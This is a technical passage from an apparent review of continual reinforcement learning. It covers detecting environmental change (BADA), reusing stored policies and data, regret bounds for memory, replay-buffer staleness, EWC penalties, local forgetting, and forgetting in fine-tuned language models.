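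Even an agent that knows the change points and has kept all its policies must choose which to reuse. In *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (Nath, D'Souza and colleagues, 2026), the agent compares experience from the new task with experience from earlier ones, then blends in only the policies from the most similar tasks. On sixteen grid-navigation tasks with known boundaries, it averaged 0.73 out of 1 during training, compared with 0.23 for learning each task from scratch. In two other methods, reusing stored policies slowed learning on these tasks. Stored policies can therefore help an agent learn new tasks, but only if it chooses well among them.

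### Changes that leave no trace

If a change does not affect the agent's observations, the KL divergence is zero and the delay formula gives no finite delay. For example, if a robot's current gait never uses one of its motors, the robot's data will be the same whether or not that motor works. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, call such changes dormant and point out that passive observation cannot reveal them. The broken motor does no harm until the robot gets a task that requires it.

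An agent can also miss a change that would help it. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) used a grid maze in which lava became safe to walk on, opening a shortcut. An agent that has learned to avoid lava has to step on it to discover that it is now safe. WorldCloner, an agent that detects changes by comparing events with rules it has learned, adapted to the shortcut faster than PPO. DreamerV2, which learns a neural model of its environment, never found the shortcut.

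The agent can look for hidden changes by probing, which means taking actions for the information they provide. In one method that Padakandla describes, the agent begins probing once its statistic passes a first threshold and changes its policy only at a second, higher one. The method requires models of both environments in advance. Also, if the two environments look the same under the old policy, the statistic increases by 1 at every step and eventually triggers the response even if nothing has changed. DARLING, from Gerogiannis and colleagues, probes at regular intervals without waiting for suspicious data, which helps it achieve regret guarantees. Regular probing reduces reward somewhat even when the environment is stable.

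### BADA: comparing behaviour

Reward is the easiest signal to monitor, but it is noisy. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva trained two cooperating agents, changed their reward function after 20,000 episodes, and compared three detectors over three runs each. A statistical test on the raw returns found the change in only one run, more than 18,000 episodes late. The same test on smoothed returns detected the change after an average of 104 episodes, but raised about 298 false alarms before the change. Their own detector, which tests how sharply the smoothed returns are varying, raised only about 11 false alarms but took 251 episodes to detect the change.

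Liu and colleagues also object that reward-based detection needs prompt rewards and hand-set thresholds. They consider states alone unreliable because quite different behaviour can lead to the same final state. BADA (Behavior-Aware Detection and Adaptation) instead compares whole trajectories. A neural network converts the states, actions and rewards in each trajectory into a point called a behaviour embedding. BADA then measures how far the cloud of points from one round of training has moved since the previous round.

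The measure is the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another:

$$\mathcal{W}(\mu,\nu) = \inf_{\gamma}\int c(x,y)\,d\gamma(x,y)$$

Here $\gamma$ is a plan for moving the mass of $\mu$ onto $\nu$, and $c(x,y)$ is the cost of moving a unit from $x$ to $y$. If every point moves from 0 in one round to 1 in the next, the distance is 1, and if every point moves to 10, the distance is 10. The KL divergence would be infinite in both cases because the distributions do not overlap, so it would not reflect the size of the jump. Liu and colleagues expect an abrupt change to produce such non-overlapping distributions.

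To decide whether a distance is large enough to indicate a change, BADA uses a permutation test. It pools the points from both rounds, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of the original sizes and measures the distance again. After $E$ shuffles, the p-value is the share that gave a distance $T_e$ at least as large as the real one, $T$:

$$p = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\mathbf{1}\{T_e \ge T\}$$

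If 10 of 1,000 shuffles do so, $p$ is 0.01. BADA declares a change if $p$ is at or below a chosen significance level. Engineers therefore don't have to choose a distance threshold for each environment, but repeated testing still causes false alarms. At a significance level of 0.01, one test per round would produce about one false alarm every 100 rounds if neither the environment nor the agent's behaviour changed. Dick and colleagues had to adjust their test for this reason. BADA's test measures changes in behaviour, so it can also react to an agent that is still learning. Liu and colleagues rely on the policy having settled before the environment changes.

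### Moving away from the old behaviour

BADA builds on a policy-learning algorithm that penalises large changes in behaviour from one round to the next. The penalty keeps learning stable in a fixed environment, but after an abrupt change it can hold the agent close to behaviour that no longer works. When BADA detects a change, it therefore adds a third term to the objective:

$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P_\theta}[R(\tau)] - \mathcal{W}(P_\theta, P_{t-1}) + \omega\,\mathcal{W}(P_\theta, P_{\text{pre}})$$

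$R(\tau)$ estimates how much better the trajectory's actions are than the previous policy's average. $P_\theta$, $P_{t-1}$ and $P_{\text{pre}}$ are the distributions of the agent's behaviour now, in the previous round, and in the last round before the change. The new term rewards the agent for moving away from its behaviour before the change. Its weight $\omega$ is the distance between the behaviour just before and just after the change point, so the term counts for more when the change is larger. When Liu and colleagues varied the weight by hand, performance peaked within the range that this rule had produced and fell when the weight was too large.

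BADA pushes an agent's behaviour away from its old behaviour, whereas EWC pulls the weights towards their old values. BADA still continues from the old policy's weights, so the agent can use what the network has already learned about interpreting images. It stores only the most recent earlier behaviour, as something to move away from, and has no set of saved policies to reuse if old conditions return.

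The push helps if good behaviour in the new environment differs from good behaviour in the old one. If the best behaviour barely changes, the reward term has to counteract the push.

### The ViZDoom experiments

Liu and colleagues tested BADA in ViZDoom, a first-person shooting game in which agents see only the screen. In each of four scenarios, something changed partway through training:

- A brightly contrasting room became dim.
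- Agents that had defended a line on a rectangular map had to defend a central point on a circular one.
- The number of enemies in a corridor fell.
- The health packs that agents had to collect changed in appearance.

The experiments compared BADA with PPO, two other algorithms that had no special response to change, and CRL-Unsup, a 2020 method by Lomonaco and colleagues. CRL-Unsup checks for a gap between short-term and long-term rewards and adapts with EWC. After the changes, BADA's reward rose faster than that of the other methods. The new health packs made little difference, and even agents without a special response recovered fairly high rewards. In the corridor, those agents kept their old behaviour and gained nothing from facing fewer enemies.

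To score detection, Liu and colleagues used F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of alarms that were real changes) and recall $R$ (the share of changes detected):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In tests with one scenario each, BADA scored from 0.78 in the corridor to 0.95 in the dimmed room. A separate test in the room scenario increased the number of changes.

| Detector | 2 changes | 4 changes | 9 changes |
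|---|---|---|---|
| BADA | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| CRL-Unsup | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Permutation test with KL divergence | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

BADA had the best F1 score each time, but a detector that scores 0.56 is a poor basis for deciding when to abandon old behaviour. An agent that found five of the nine changes and raised four false alarms would get about that score. Liu and colleagues suggest that frequent changes left the policies too little time to settle, so their behaviour was still erratic when the next change came. F1 also doesn't measure how long each detection took.

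### What the test with known change points shows about retention

Liu and colleagues then gave every method the true change points, so that only the responses differed. BADA recovered faster and reached higher rewards than CRL-Unsup's EWC-based adaptation, PPO restarted from scratch, and a version of BADA that used the KL divergence. In these scenarios, pushing behaviour away from the old optimum worked better than protecting old weights with EWC. This is Liu and colleagues' most direct evidence for doubting that remembering earlier tasks helps an agent adapt.

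The comparison between BADA and CRL-Unsup does not show that EWC slowed learning, because the two agents differ in other ways and the test did not include the same agent with and without the EWC penalty. In the experiments with unknown change points, CRL-Unsup adapted better than the agents with no special response to changes, both in the dimmed room and when the map changed. EWC may not have caused that advantage, but it evidently did not prevent the agent from adapting.

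The comparison with a restart even supports keeping some old knowledge, since BADA kept its trained weights and the restarted agent did not. Similarly, Yang (2026) found in *Changepoint-Aware World Models* that an agent recovered faster when it deleted old data but kept its dynamics model than when it also reset the model.

EWC was also the only retention method in the test. Replay, frozen networks and LCPO, which leaves the policy free to change in the current context, might have done better or worse. All four scenarios came from one game, and three changed the surroundings or the number of enemies but left the agent's goal much the same. To isolate how much retention hurts adaptation, researchers would need to train identical agents with and without protection against forgetting, signal each change to both, and make sure no earlier condition returned.

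## Do past conditions return, and what is memory of them worth?

An agent gains from remembering an old condition only if that condition, or one much like it, returns. Supporters of retention and supporters of discarding disagree about whether this happens often enough to matter. Meta-reinforcement learning and change detection depend less on conditions returning, although a change detector that keeps a library of old policies benefits from the library only if they do. Online learning theory, which studies repeated decisions made as data arrive, can quantify the value of such memories.

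### The price of memory

Suppose an agent picks one of $K$ actions in each of $T$ rounds and then sees the losses of all $K$ actions. *Equipping Experts/Bandits with Long-term Memory* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2019) compares the agent's total loss with that of a sequence of actions chosen in hindsight. The sequence has $S$ stretches, each with a single action, and uses only $n$ distinct actions. The agent knows neither the actions nor where the stretches begin. If $n$ is much smaller than $S$, the same few actions repeatedly return as the best.

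Yoav Freund asked whether an agent could take advantage of this, and Bousquet and Warmuth answered in 2002 with an efficient algorithm. In the notation of Zheng and colleagues, the regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{T\left(S\ln\frac{nT}{S} + n\ln\frac{K}{n}\right)}$$

In *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization*, Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan (2026) explain terms of this kind by counting the sequences the agent must distinguish. Since $\ln(nT/S)$ equals $\ln(T/S) + \ln n$, the bracket is a sum of three parts. The table gives their values for 100,000 rounds, 1,000 actions and 100 stretches. With $n = 100$, every stretch has a different best action, so none recurs.

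| Cost | Formula | $n = 3$ | $n = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating the switches | $S\ln(T/S)$ | 691 | 691 |
| Choosing among the $n$ actions in each stretch | $S\ln n$ | 110 | 461 |
| Finding which $n$ of the $K$ actions matter | $n\ln(K/n)$ | 17 | 230 |
| Sum | | 818 | 1,382 |
| Bound on regret | $\sqrt{T \times \text{sum}}$ | 9,045 | 11,754 |

The bound is about a quarter lower when only three actions take turns. It leaves out constant factors, so the ratio is more meaningful than the figures themselves. When nothing recurs, the sum equals $S\ln(T/S) + S\ln K$, the same as for ordinary tracking, which finds each switch and then searches all 1,000 actions afresh. Memory reduces the search term from 691 to 127 but does not reduce the term for finding the switches.

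Memory would help far more if the agent were told when changes happened. An agent that knew the switch points and relearned after each one would have a bound of $\sqrt{TS\ln K}$, or about 8,300. If it also knew which stretches shared a best action, the bound would be $\sqrt{Tn\ln K}$, or about 1,440.

Zheng and colleagues also give an algorithm that lets an agent keep old knowledge without it interfering with adaptation. It stores a long-term weight $w_t(i)$ for each action $i$, and a separate confidence $z_t(i)$, between 0 and 1, that the action is good at present. It picks actions with probability proportional to $z_t(i)\,w_t(i)$. The confidence also scales the feedback that changes the long-term weight, so an action with low confidence keeps most of its weight. When the action becomes good again, the agent mainly has to raise $z_t(i)$.

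At $n = 100$ the bound is no worse than the bound for ordinary tracking. In this idealised setting, separately stored memory does little harm even if the agent never uses it. If old knowledge harms an agent, the harm must come from how the agent stores or uses it, for example, from storing it in weights that new learning also needs.

That conclusion rests on strong assumptions: the list of actions is fixed, the agent sees every action's loss, and its choices do not affect later rounds. The last assumption fails for a robot, since a fall changes every state that follows. The theory also defines recurrence more loosely than most robotics would, because only the best action has to return, not the whole environment.

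Memory is also less useful when relearning adds little regret. Assos and colleagues consider decisions made up of $d$ adjustable numbers, where the best decision switches $k$ times among $m$ possibilities. If the loss curves upwards in every direction, an agent can relearn after each switch with a total regret of about $k$, regardless of $d$, and memory cannot improve on that rate. For a broader class of losses, which includes squared error in linear prediction, relearning gives a regret of about $dk$, while ideal use of memory gives about $md + k$. With $d = 100$, $k = 1{,}000$ and $m = 2$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is 100,000 with relearning and 1,200 with ideal use of memory. But the known way to achieve the lower regret takes time exponential in $d$. Under a conjecture about the difficulty of finding hidden patterns in random hypergraphs, no fast algorithm can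 guarantee much less than $k\sqrt{d}$, or about 10,000 in this example.

### When the agent sees only its own reward

Reinforcement-learning agents, like agents in a bandit problem, do not see what their other actions would have earned. In the bandit problem, the direct extension of the memory bound is $\sqrt{TK(S\ln T + n\ln K)}$, which is about 342,000 for the example with three recurring actions. Losses lie between −1 and 1, so regret over 100,000 rounds cannot exceed 200,000, and the bound guarantees nothing. Zheng and colleagues regard the improvement over ordinary tracking as negligible because the factor $\sqrt{K}$ outweighs it.

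An agent has to try an action to find out whether it has become the best, so remembering three good actions does not reveal that a fourth has overtaken them. Zheng and colleagues found an exception when very few actions have a non-zero loss in any round. If the best action also keeps switching among the same few, memory can sometimes guarantee that average regret shrinks over a long run when ordinary tracking bounds cannot.

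Azizi, György and colleagues (2022), in *Non-stationary Bandits and Meta-Learning with a Small Set of Optimal Arms*, find another case in which memory helps. Their example is a shop whose customers come from recurring groups, so only a small part of its catalogue is ever anyone's favourite. Their algorithm learns a short list of $M$ actions and occasionally tries a random action instead. With $K$ available actions, $N$ tasks, $T$ total steps and many changes, the main term of its regret is about $M\sqrt{MNT}$, compared with $\sqrt{KNT}$ for standard methods. The short list therefore has the better bound only if $M^3$ is less than $K$, which for 1,000 products means fewer than ten favourites. The algorithm must also be given the number of tasks in advance, which an agent facing unannounced changes would not have.

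### Permanent and transient values

An agent that does not know whether conditions will return can hedge. Anand and Precup (2023), in *Prediction and Control in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, split the value function into a permanent part, which changes slowly, and a transient part, which changes quickly and then fades:

$$V(s) = V^{P}(s) + V^{T}(s)$$

At every step the agent corrects the transient part by temporal-difference learning. In a table of values the update is

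$$V^{T}(s) \leftarrow V^{T}(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Every $k$ steps, the agent moves the permanent part a little towards the combined estimate for the states it has recently visited, and then shrinks the transient part:

$$V^{P}(s) \leftarrow V^{P}(s) + \bar\alpha\,[\,V(s) - V^{P}(s)\,], \qquad V^{T} \leftarrow \lambda V^{T}$$

The step size $\bar\alpha$ is smaller than $\alpha$, and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. The agent does not need to know the task boundaries. In a small grid world whose rewards swapped without notice, Anand and Precup found that at least one value of $\lambda$ beat ordinary Q-learning for every $k$ they tried.

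If tasks come at random from a fixed set, the permanent part converges to the average of their value functions. For example, if a state is worth 8 in one task and 2 in another, and the two are equally common, its permanent value settles at 5. After a switch from the second task to the first, an agent that clears its transient part starts with an error of 3, while an ordinary learner starts with an error of 6.

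Suppose the state's value changes to −4 for good. The permanent value is 9 away, so the transient part has to learn a correction of −9. With $\bar\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.75$, the next update then moves the permanent value to 4.1 and shrinks the correction to −6.75. The estimate becomes −2.65, so the agent has to relearn 1.35 that it already knew. The amount to relearn shrinks as the permanent value approaches −4. After ten such updates, with the transient part relearning fully in between, the permanent value is only about 3 away. Hedging therefore causes extra relearning when old conditions do not return, but this is temporary if the new condition lasts.

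Anand and Precup tested a deep version of the split agent on an endless grid of coloured items, where red and blue items swapped rewards of −1 and +2 every 150,000 steps. With the same total number of weights, the split agent collected more reward than both a standard DQN agent and one with a separate output for each task, even though the researchers told the latter which task it faced. An agent with twice as many weights as the standard one started slowly but eventually caught up with a split agent of the same size. Splitting the values seems to help most when the network is small for its environment.

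The two reward schemes in that test kept returning, but a later experiment comes closer to a change that never reverses. Anand and Precup (2026), in *Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, keep the permanent part in a neural network but put the transient part in a fixed-size table that drops the least recently used entries when full. They trained agents on one image-based task for 250,000 steps and then on a new one for 50,000. The split agent adapted faster than CompoNet, which combines a library of past policies with a new one, and faster than an agent that reinitialised its whole network, even though only those two were told when the task changed. So keeping a permanent part as a hedge did not stop the agent from adapting quickly, at least in a task with five states and five actions. The table adds settings to tune, including its size and how widely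 it generalises.

### Libraries and mistaken reuse

A library keeps a separate policy or model for each condition, as MBCD does. *Flow-Corrected Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Contextual Bandits* (2026) presents a bandit algorithm that stores what it has learned about each set of rewards and reloads it when the same set returns. The paper reports 59% less regret than the best competing method over 2,000 rounds. The test suited a library well because the rewards switched among only three sets, and each set returned exactly as before.

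Searching a library of stored policies is often a bigger burden than storing it, because the agent may have to try wrong policies before it finds one that fits. Suppose the agent loses 500 units of reward when it relearns a condition and 5 units each time it tries a stored policy. With ten stored policies, it loses 50 units if it searches the whole library after a change, so the library increases total reward only if more than one change in ten brings back a condition it holds. With a hundred policies, the agent would lose as much reward in a full search as in relearning.

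The agent can also reuse the wrong data. *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning* (Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi, 2026) analyses this problem for an agent that makes noisy observations to estimate a quantity that jumps $S$ times among $M$ values. An agent that knows the change points but starts afresh after each one has a total error of about $\sigma\sqrt{ST}$ over $T$ observations, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. If it could pool all the data from earlier visits to the current value, its error would be about $\sigma\sqrt{MT}$. With $\sigma = 1$, 100,000 observations, 100 changes and four values, the total error is about 3,160 without pooling and 630 with it.

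Without known change points, the agent will notice some changes late and miss others. Data from one condition then end up in the record of another, and the agent repeats the mistake whenever it uses that record. Gafni and colleagues propose an algorithm that limits the total influence of each stored block of data. They show that without a limit, the error can grow at least about as fast as $T^{5/8}$, whereas ideal reuse would keep it to $T^{1/2}$. In their simulations, more reuse always helped when the records were clean, but a moderate amount worked best when they were contaminated.

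The algorithm matches the ideal rate, up to logarithmic factors, only if the number of changes is at most about $\sqrt{T}$, which is 316 in this example. Gafni and colleagues prove that no method can match that rate when changes are much more frequent, because detecting each change takes time. An environment that keeps returning to the same few conditions can therefore still change too often for an agent to benefit fully from remembering them.

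### Which conditions come back

The case that past conditions return is fairly good for computer workloads. Gafni and colleagues give the example of a cloud service whose demand jumps when groups of customers connect or disconnect, and repeats when the same groups are active again, but they don't measure this. Indirect evidence comes from Hamadanian and colleagues' cluster experiments on real workloads, where LCPO's lead over the other online methods was large on one workload and negligible on the other. Workloads may also return without repeating exactly. Hamadanian and colleagues show a smoothly varying process in which a slightly more sensitive detector found 34 change points, none of them meaningful. An agent facing such a process would do better to estimate how similar two situations are than to decide whether they are the same.

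The evidence on repaired robots comes from simulations in which researchers restored the damaged limb on a schedule. These tests show how much memory helps if a repair restores the old dynamics, but not how often real repairs do so. A new motor, for example, may not respond exactly like the old one.

Wear is the clearest case of one-way change, and little theory applies to it. Anand and Precup say their analysis does not cover the continuous wear of robot parts, because it assumes that the environment stays fixed for some time between changes. But one condition can recur while another degrades. Gafni and colleagues tested their algorithm on readings from an electronic nose repeatedly exposed to three concentrations of a chemical, taken from a year-long dataset on sensor drift. Exactly the same concentration can return after the sensor's response to it has changed. Their algorithm still beat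 both restarting learning after each detected change and steadily discounting old data, though the researchers had chosen the order of the concentrations.

### Language models

Language models are the strongest practical case for retaining old skills. When developers train a model further to improve one skill, the training data shifts towards that skill, but users keep asking for all the others. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) points out that people expect a single model to reason mathematically, use computer tools and handle images.

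In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared two ways of teaching a model a new skill. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce given answers, while reinforcement learning has it produce its own answers and rewards correct ones. They trained a small model (Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters) on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, instruction-following and programming. They tried dozens of settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old skills. Reinforcement learning left the old skills almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning had to lose some of them to reach similar scores on the new task. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models.

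Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference in forgetting to how far training moves the model from its original behaviour. Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the model gives one 30% of the time and the other 10%. Reinforcement learning reinforces correct answers the model already gives, so the model tends to keep favouring the first. Supervised examples might all use the second, which forces a bigger change. In their experiments, the KL divergence between the old and new models, measured only on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot. It accounted for 96% of the variation in a small image experiment and 71% in language models. In the image experiment, supervised training on examples built to minimise this divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

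*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) later reported that supervised fine-tuning causes far less forgetting than earlier studies suggested if developers take old skills into account when choosing its settings. Retaining old skills may also slow the learning of new ones. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model of the same size to answer science questions. They found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's internal circuits than supervised fine-tuning did, but learned the new task more slowly. Preserving the circuits may not have caused the delay, because the two methods also learn from different data.

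### What an agent can learn about recurrence

An agent can look for recurrence by checking whether present conditions match earlier ones. Gafni and colleagues compare the average of the current observations, $\bar X_A$, with that of each stored block, $\bar X_b$:

$$Q_b = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{N_A N_b}{N_A + N_b}}\;\big|\bar X_A - \bar X_b\big|$$

Here $N_A$ and $N_b$ are the numbers of observations, and a small $Q_b$ means the two are compatible. Suppose the averages differ by 0.3, the noise is 1 and the stored block has 400 observations. After 25 new observations, $Q_b$ is about 1.5, which chance could easily produce. After 400, it is about 4.2, which would be very unlikely if the conditions were the same. An agent that decides early will sometimes mistake a new condition for an old one, but if it waits, it gets less use out of its memory.

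With a record of such matches, the agent can estimate how often a change brings a new condition. I. J. Good published a simple rule for this in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing: divide the number of conditions seen exactly once by the total number of stretches. If six conditions have each appeared exactly once in 40 stretches, the chance that the next stretch will bring a new condition is about 15%. The rule treats stretches as random draws from a fixed set of conditions, so it is unreliable for a bearing that is wearing out. The order of the conditions is more informative in that case, since friction that has only ever risen is unlikely to fall by itself.

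It is harder to decide that a particular condition has gone for good. If it has not returned in 60 changes, and its chance of returning is the same at every change, that chance is probably below 5%. But a seasonal condition's chance of returning varies with the time of year. From January to July, a seasonal rise in temperature looks just like a permanent one. The electricity-price agent that Kumar and colleagues describe trains each new network on the latest twelve months of data, so it never has two complete winters to compare. To learn whether winter prices follow a pattern, it would have to keep at least a summary of earlier years.

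## When old knowledge slows learning and when it merely goes unused

Old knowledge slows learning only if the learning process still uses it, for instance because training batches include old data or a penalty keeps the weights close to their old values. If the electricity-price agent kept its summary of earlier winters in a file that its training never reads, the file would take up storage and have no other effect.

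In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) warn against confusing stability with never changing. In their view, overwriting old knowledge does harm only if it damages an ability that still applies or that the agent may need again. They add that spare capacity does not solve the problem, because an agent with room for both old and new estimates still has to work out which should persist and which should follow current conditions.

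### Stale data in the replay buffer

Suppose an action always earned a reward of +1 and, after a change, always earns −1. The agent takes this action at every step and fits a reward model to its replay buffer by minimising the squared error. The best fit is the average of the stored rewards:

$$\hat r = \frac{n_{\text{new}}\times(-1) + n_{\text{old}}\times(+1)}{n_{\text{new}} + n_{\text{old}}}$$

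The estimate therefore stays positive until new samples outnumber old ones, and how long that takes depends on which data the buffer drops. For example, suppose the change comes after a million steps and the buffer holds 100,000 samples. A first-in-first-out buffer replaces one old sample with a new one at each step, so the estimate changes sign after 50,000 steps. If the buffer instead keeps a uniform sample of the agent's whole history, the sign changes only after another million steps.

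| Steps after the change | Estimate, first-in-first-out | Estimate, uniform sample of history |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 100,000 | −1 | 0.82 |
| 1,000,000 | −1 | 0 |

With the uniform sample, the estimate takes 19 million steps to reach −0.9.

Only samples of this action count. If the agent used to take the action once every ten steps and now takes it once every hundred, the sign changes after about 91,000 steps with the first-in-first-out buffer and after 10 million steps with the uniform sample.

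CLEAR keeps a uniform sample of past experience but draws half of every batch from new experience. If a reward model were trained on that mixture, its prediction would drop to about 0 almost at once, but would reach only −0.09 after 100,000 steps and −0.5 after a million. Rolnick and colleagues' tests did not reveal this bias because, as Meinert and colleagues note, none of the tests required CLEAR to revise behaviour that had become invalid.

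Prioritised replay can slow adaptation further. It replays transitions with large prediction errors more often, on the assumption that the agent has most to learn from them. But once the value function has adapted to a change, old transitions often have the largest errors because they no longer match the environment. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) therefore sets priorities by a measure that separates changes in the environment from improvements in the policy. On four simulated control tasks, this improved off-policy agents' performance by 11.54% over the best existing replay methods.

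A flipped reward is an extreme case, since the old data are as wrong as they could be. Data that are only slightly wrong can still help. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an agent that estimates one quantity from $n_{\text{old}}$ old observations and $n_{\text{new}}$ fresh ones. The noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the old observations are off by $M$ on average. If the agent gives the old data a weight of $w$ and the fresh data the rest, its mean squared error is

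$$w^2\left(M^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{old}}}\right) + (1-w)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{new}}}$$

The $M^2$ term is the bias from stale data, and the rest is noise. The error is smallest when

$$w = \frac{1/n_{\text{new}}}{(M/\sigma)^2 + 1/n_{\text{old}} + 1/n_{\text{new}}}$$

Suppose an agent has 10,000 old observations, with noise of 1 and a mismatch of 0.05. It should give the old data 79% of the weight when it has 100 fresh observations, but only 4% when it has 10,000. For the flipped reward, where $M = 2$, the old data should already get less than 1% of the weight after 100 fresh observations.

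*What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) applies the same idea to robots that train in simulation and then continue on real hardware. The simulated data have the wrong dynamics, but keeping them in the replay buffer makes the value estimates change more gradually, which stabilises early learning. Training on hardware starts with half real and half simulated data, and the simulated share then falls to zero. An agent could phase out data from before a change in the same way if the time of the change were known.

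### Penalties on changing the weights

EWC can cause an error that does not clear with time. Take a network with a single weight $\theta$. The old task's optimum is 0 and the new task's is 1. The new loss has a curvature of 1, and the penalty has a strength of 4 (the product of $\lambda$ and $F$). Training then minimises

$$J(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2 + \tfrac{4}{2}\,\theta^2$$

Setting the derivative $(\theta - 1) + 4\theta$ to zero gives $\theta = 0.2$. At that point, 64% of the new task's original loss remains, and further training will not reduce it.

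The penalty adds curvature, which makes gradient descent converge faster. With a step size of 0.1, each step halves the protected weight's remaining distance to 0.2. Without the penalty, each step closes only a tenth of the remaining distance to 1. After ten steps, the protected weight is almost at 0.2 and the free one has reached 0.65. An engineer who saw the protected agent's learning curve flatten early might mistake this for quick adaptation.

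A first-in-first-out buffer drops stale samples as new ones arrive, but nothing in the EWC formula weakens the penalty over time. Penalties from successive tasks also add up. If ten old tasks each pulled the weight towards 0 with a strength of 4, it would settle at about 0.02. Meinert and colleagues similarly criticize consolidation methods in general for lacking a learned criterion for relaxing obsolete constraints.

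Larger networks can avoid the error if some of their weights do not affect the old task. Suppose a second weight is of this kind, and the new task requires only that the two weights add up to 1. The network can leave the first weight at 0 and set the second to 1. This satisfies the new task perfectly and incurs no penalty, so the old knowledge goes unused but does no harm.

That solution is unavailable when the agent must act differently in a situation that looks the same as before. Any weight that could change the agent's action there also affects the old action, so EWC will treat it as important. Meinert and colleagues describe a method by Kessler and colleagues that gives each objective its own output layer and uses rewards to infer which objective applies. This keeps contradictory policies separate, but training relies on known task boundaries and the network grows with every task.

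### Why large and small buffers can both fail

A change may affect only part of what an agent knows. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) studied this case with agents that learn a model of their environment and use it to plan. The test was LoCA (Local Change Adaptation), which van Seijen and colleagues introduced in 2020.

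The environment has two goals. At first, the agent earns a reward of 4 for reaching T1 and 2 for reaching T2, so from most places it should head for T1. Then the reward at T1 falls to 1 without the agent being told. After that, every training episode starts in a small zone around T1 that the agent cannot leave. The researchers regularly pause training and test the agent from starting points outside the zone. To do well, the agent has to learn the new reward at T1 while remembering how to reach T2, although it gets no new data about T2.

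A large first-in-first-out buffer still contains many samples with the old reward of 4. If a share $p$ of the samples at T1 are old, the model's reward estimate there is $4p + (1-p)$. This exceeds the 2 available at T2 when more than a third of the samples are old, so an agent that ignores travel time will keep choosing the wrong goal. A small buffer soon drops the old rewards, but it also drops older samples from the rest of the environment, so the model forgets T2.

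Local forgetting deletes old data only near the places the agent is visiting. The agent first moves at random and trains a network to represent states as points, with states that are one action apart close together and others further apart. It then freezes this network and uses it to measure distances. When a new transition arrives, the agent finds all stored transitions that began within a set distance of it. If their number has reached a set limit, the agent deletes the oldest before storing the new one. Each visit to T1 therefore removes a stale reward, while data from the rest of the environment stay in the buffer, however old they are.

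Across ten runs of each version, only agents with local forgetting adapted to the change on a task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. Their buffer held about 30,000 samples at the end, compared with 4.5 million in the best first-in-first-out buffer. Agents whose buffer kept a uniform sample of all experience also failed to adapt.

In a grid world with 256 states, local forgetting succeeded with about 25,600 samples, while a first-in-first-out buffer of the same size failed. First-in-first-out buffers of 900,000 and 1.8 million samples performed nearly optimally for a time, because new rewards at T1 outnumbered the old ones while some data about T2 remained. Performance fell again as the T2 data dropped out.

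A similar test of DreamerV2 used a two-jointed arm that had to reach one of two targets, T1 or T2. With a large first-in-first-out buffer, the model estimated the reward at T1 as about 2.5, the value that equal numbers of old and new samples would give, instead of the correct value of 1. With a small buffer, it estimated T1 correctly but forgot T2. With local forgetting, it estimated the rewards at both targets correctly. For DreamerV2, local forgetting erases only the stored reward and keeps the rest of the old trajectory, so the agent can still learn from it how the arm moves.

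Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues remark that completely preventing catastrophic forgetting "might even be hurting the performance" in LoCA, since the agent must forget part of the old task to do well in the new one. The failure of the uniform sample supports this, although they did not test EWC or other ways of protecting weights. The test is equally hard for an agent that discards everything, because it could not find T2 again.

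The experiments changed only rewards. If the dynamics also changed, the distances between states could change too, and the agent would have to keep relearning how to measure them. Local forgetting also leaves stale data in place for states the agent no longer visits.

### Deleting old data after a change in dynamics

A change to a robot's body can affect almost all the data it collects. Yang tested three responses to such changes in a simulated two-legged walker controlled by DreamerV3, a successor to DreamerV2. A passive agent kept training on its full buffer. A second agent kept its networks but cut its buffer from about 150,000 transitions to roughly the newest 10,000. A third reset the part of its model that predicts the dynamics but kept its policy and the network that encodes observations. The table gives average returns.

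| Change | Frames after the change | Passive | Old data deleted | Dynamics model reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | First 30,000 | 268 | 323 | 171 |
| Gravity doubled | 30,000 to 90,000 | 256 | 459 | 441 |
| Motor strength halved | First 30,000 | 172 | 278 | 183 |
| Motor strength halved | 30,000 to 90,000 | 173 | 467 | 440 |

Deleting old data helped soonest. Resetting the dynamics model led to a second drop in performance while the agent relearned how its body moved, but the agent had nearly caught up by the later period. Yang treats the remaining gap as a tie.

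The agents had trained for about 190,000 frames before the change and only 90,000 after it, so old data still outnumbered new data at the end of the test. This helps explain why the passive agent did so badly. It might have recovered with more time.

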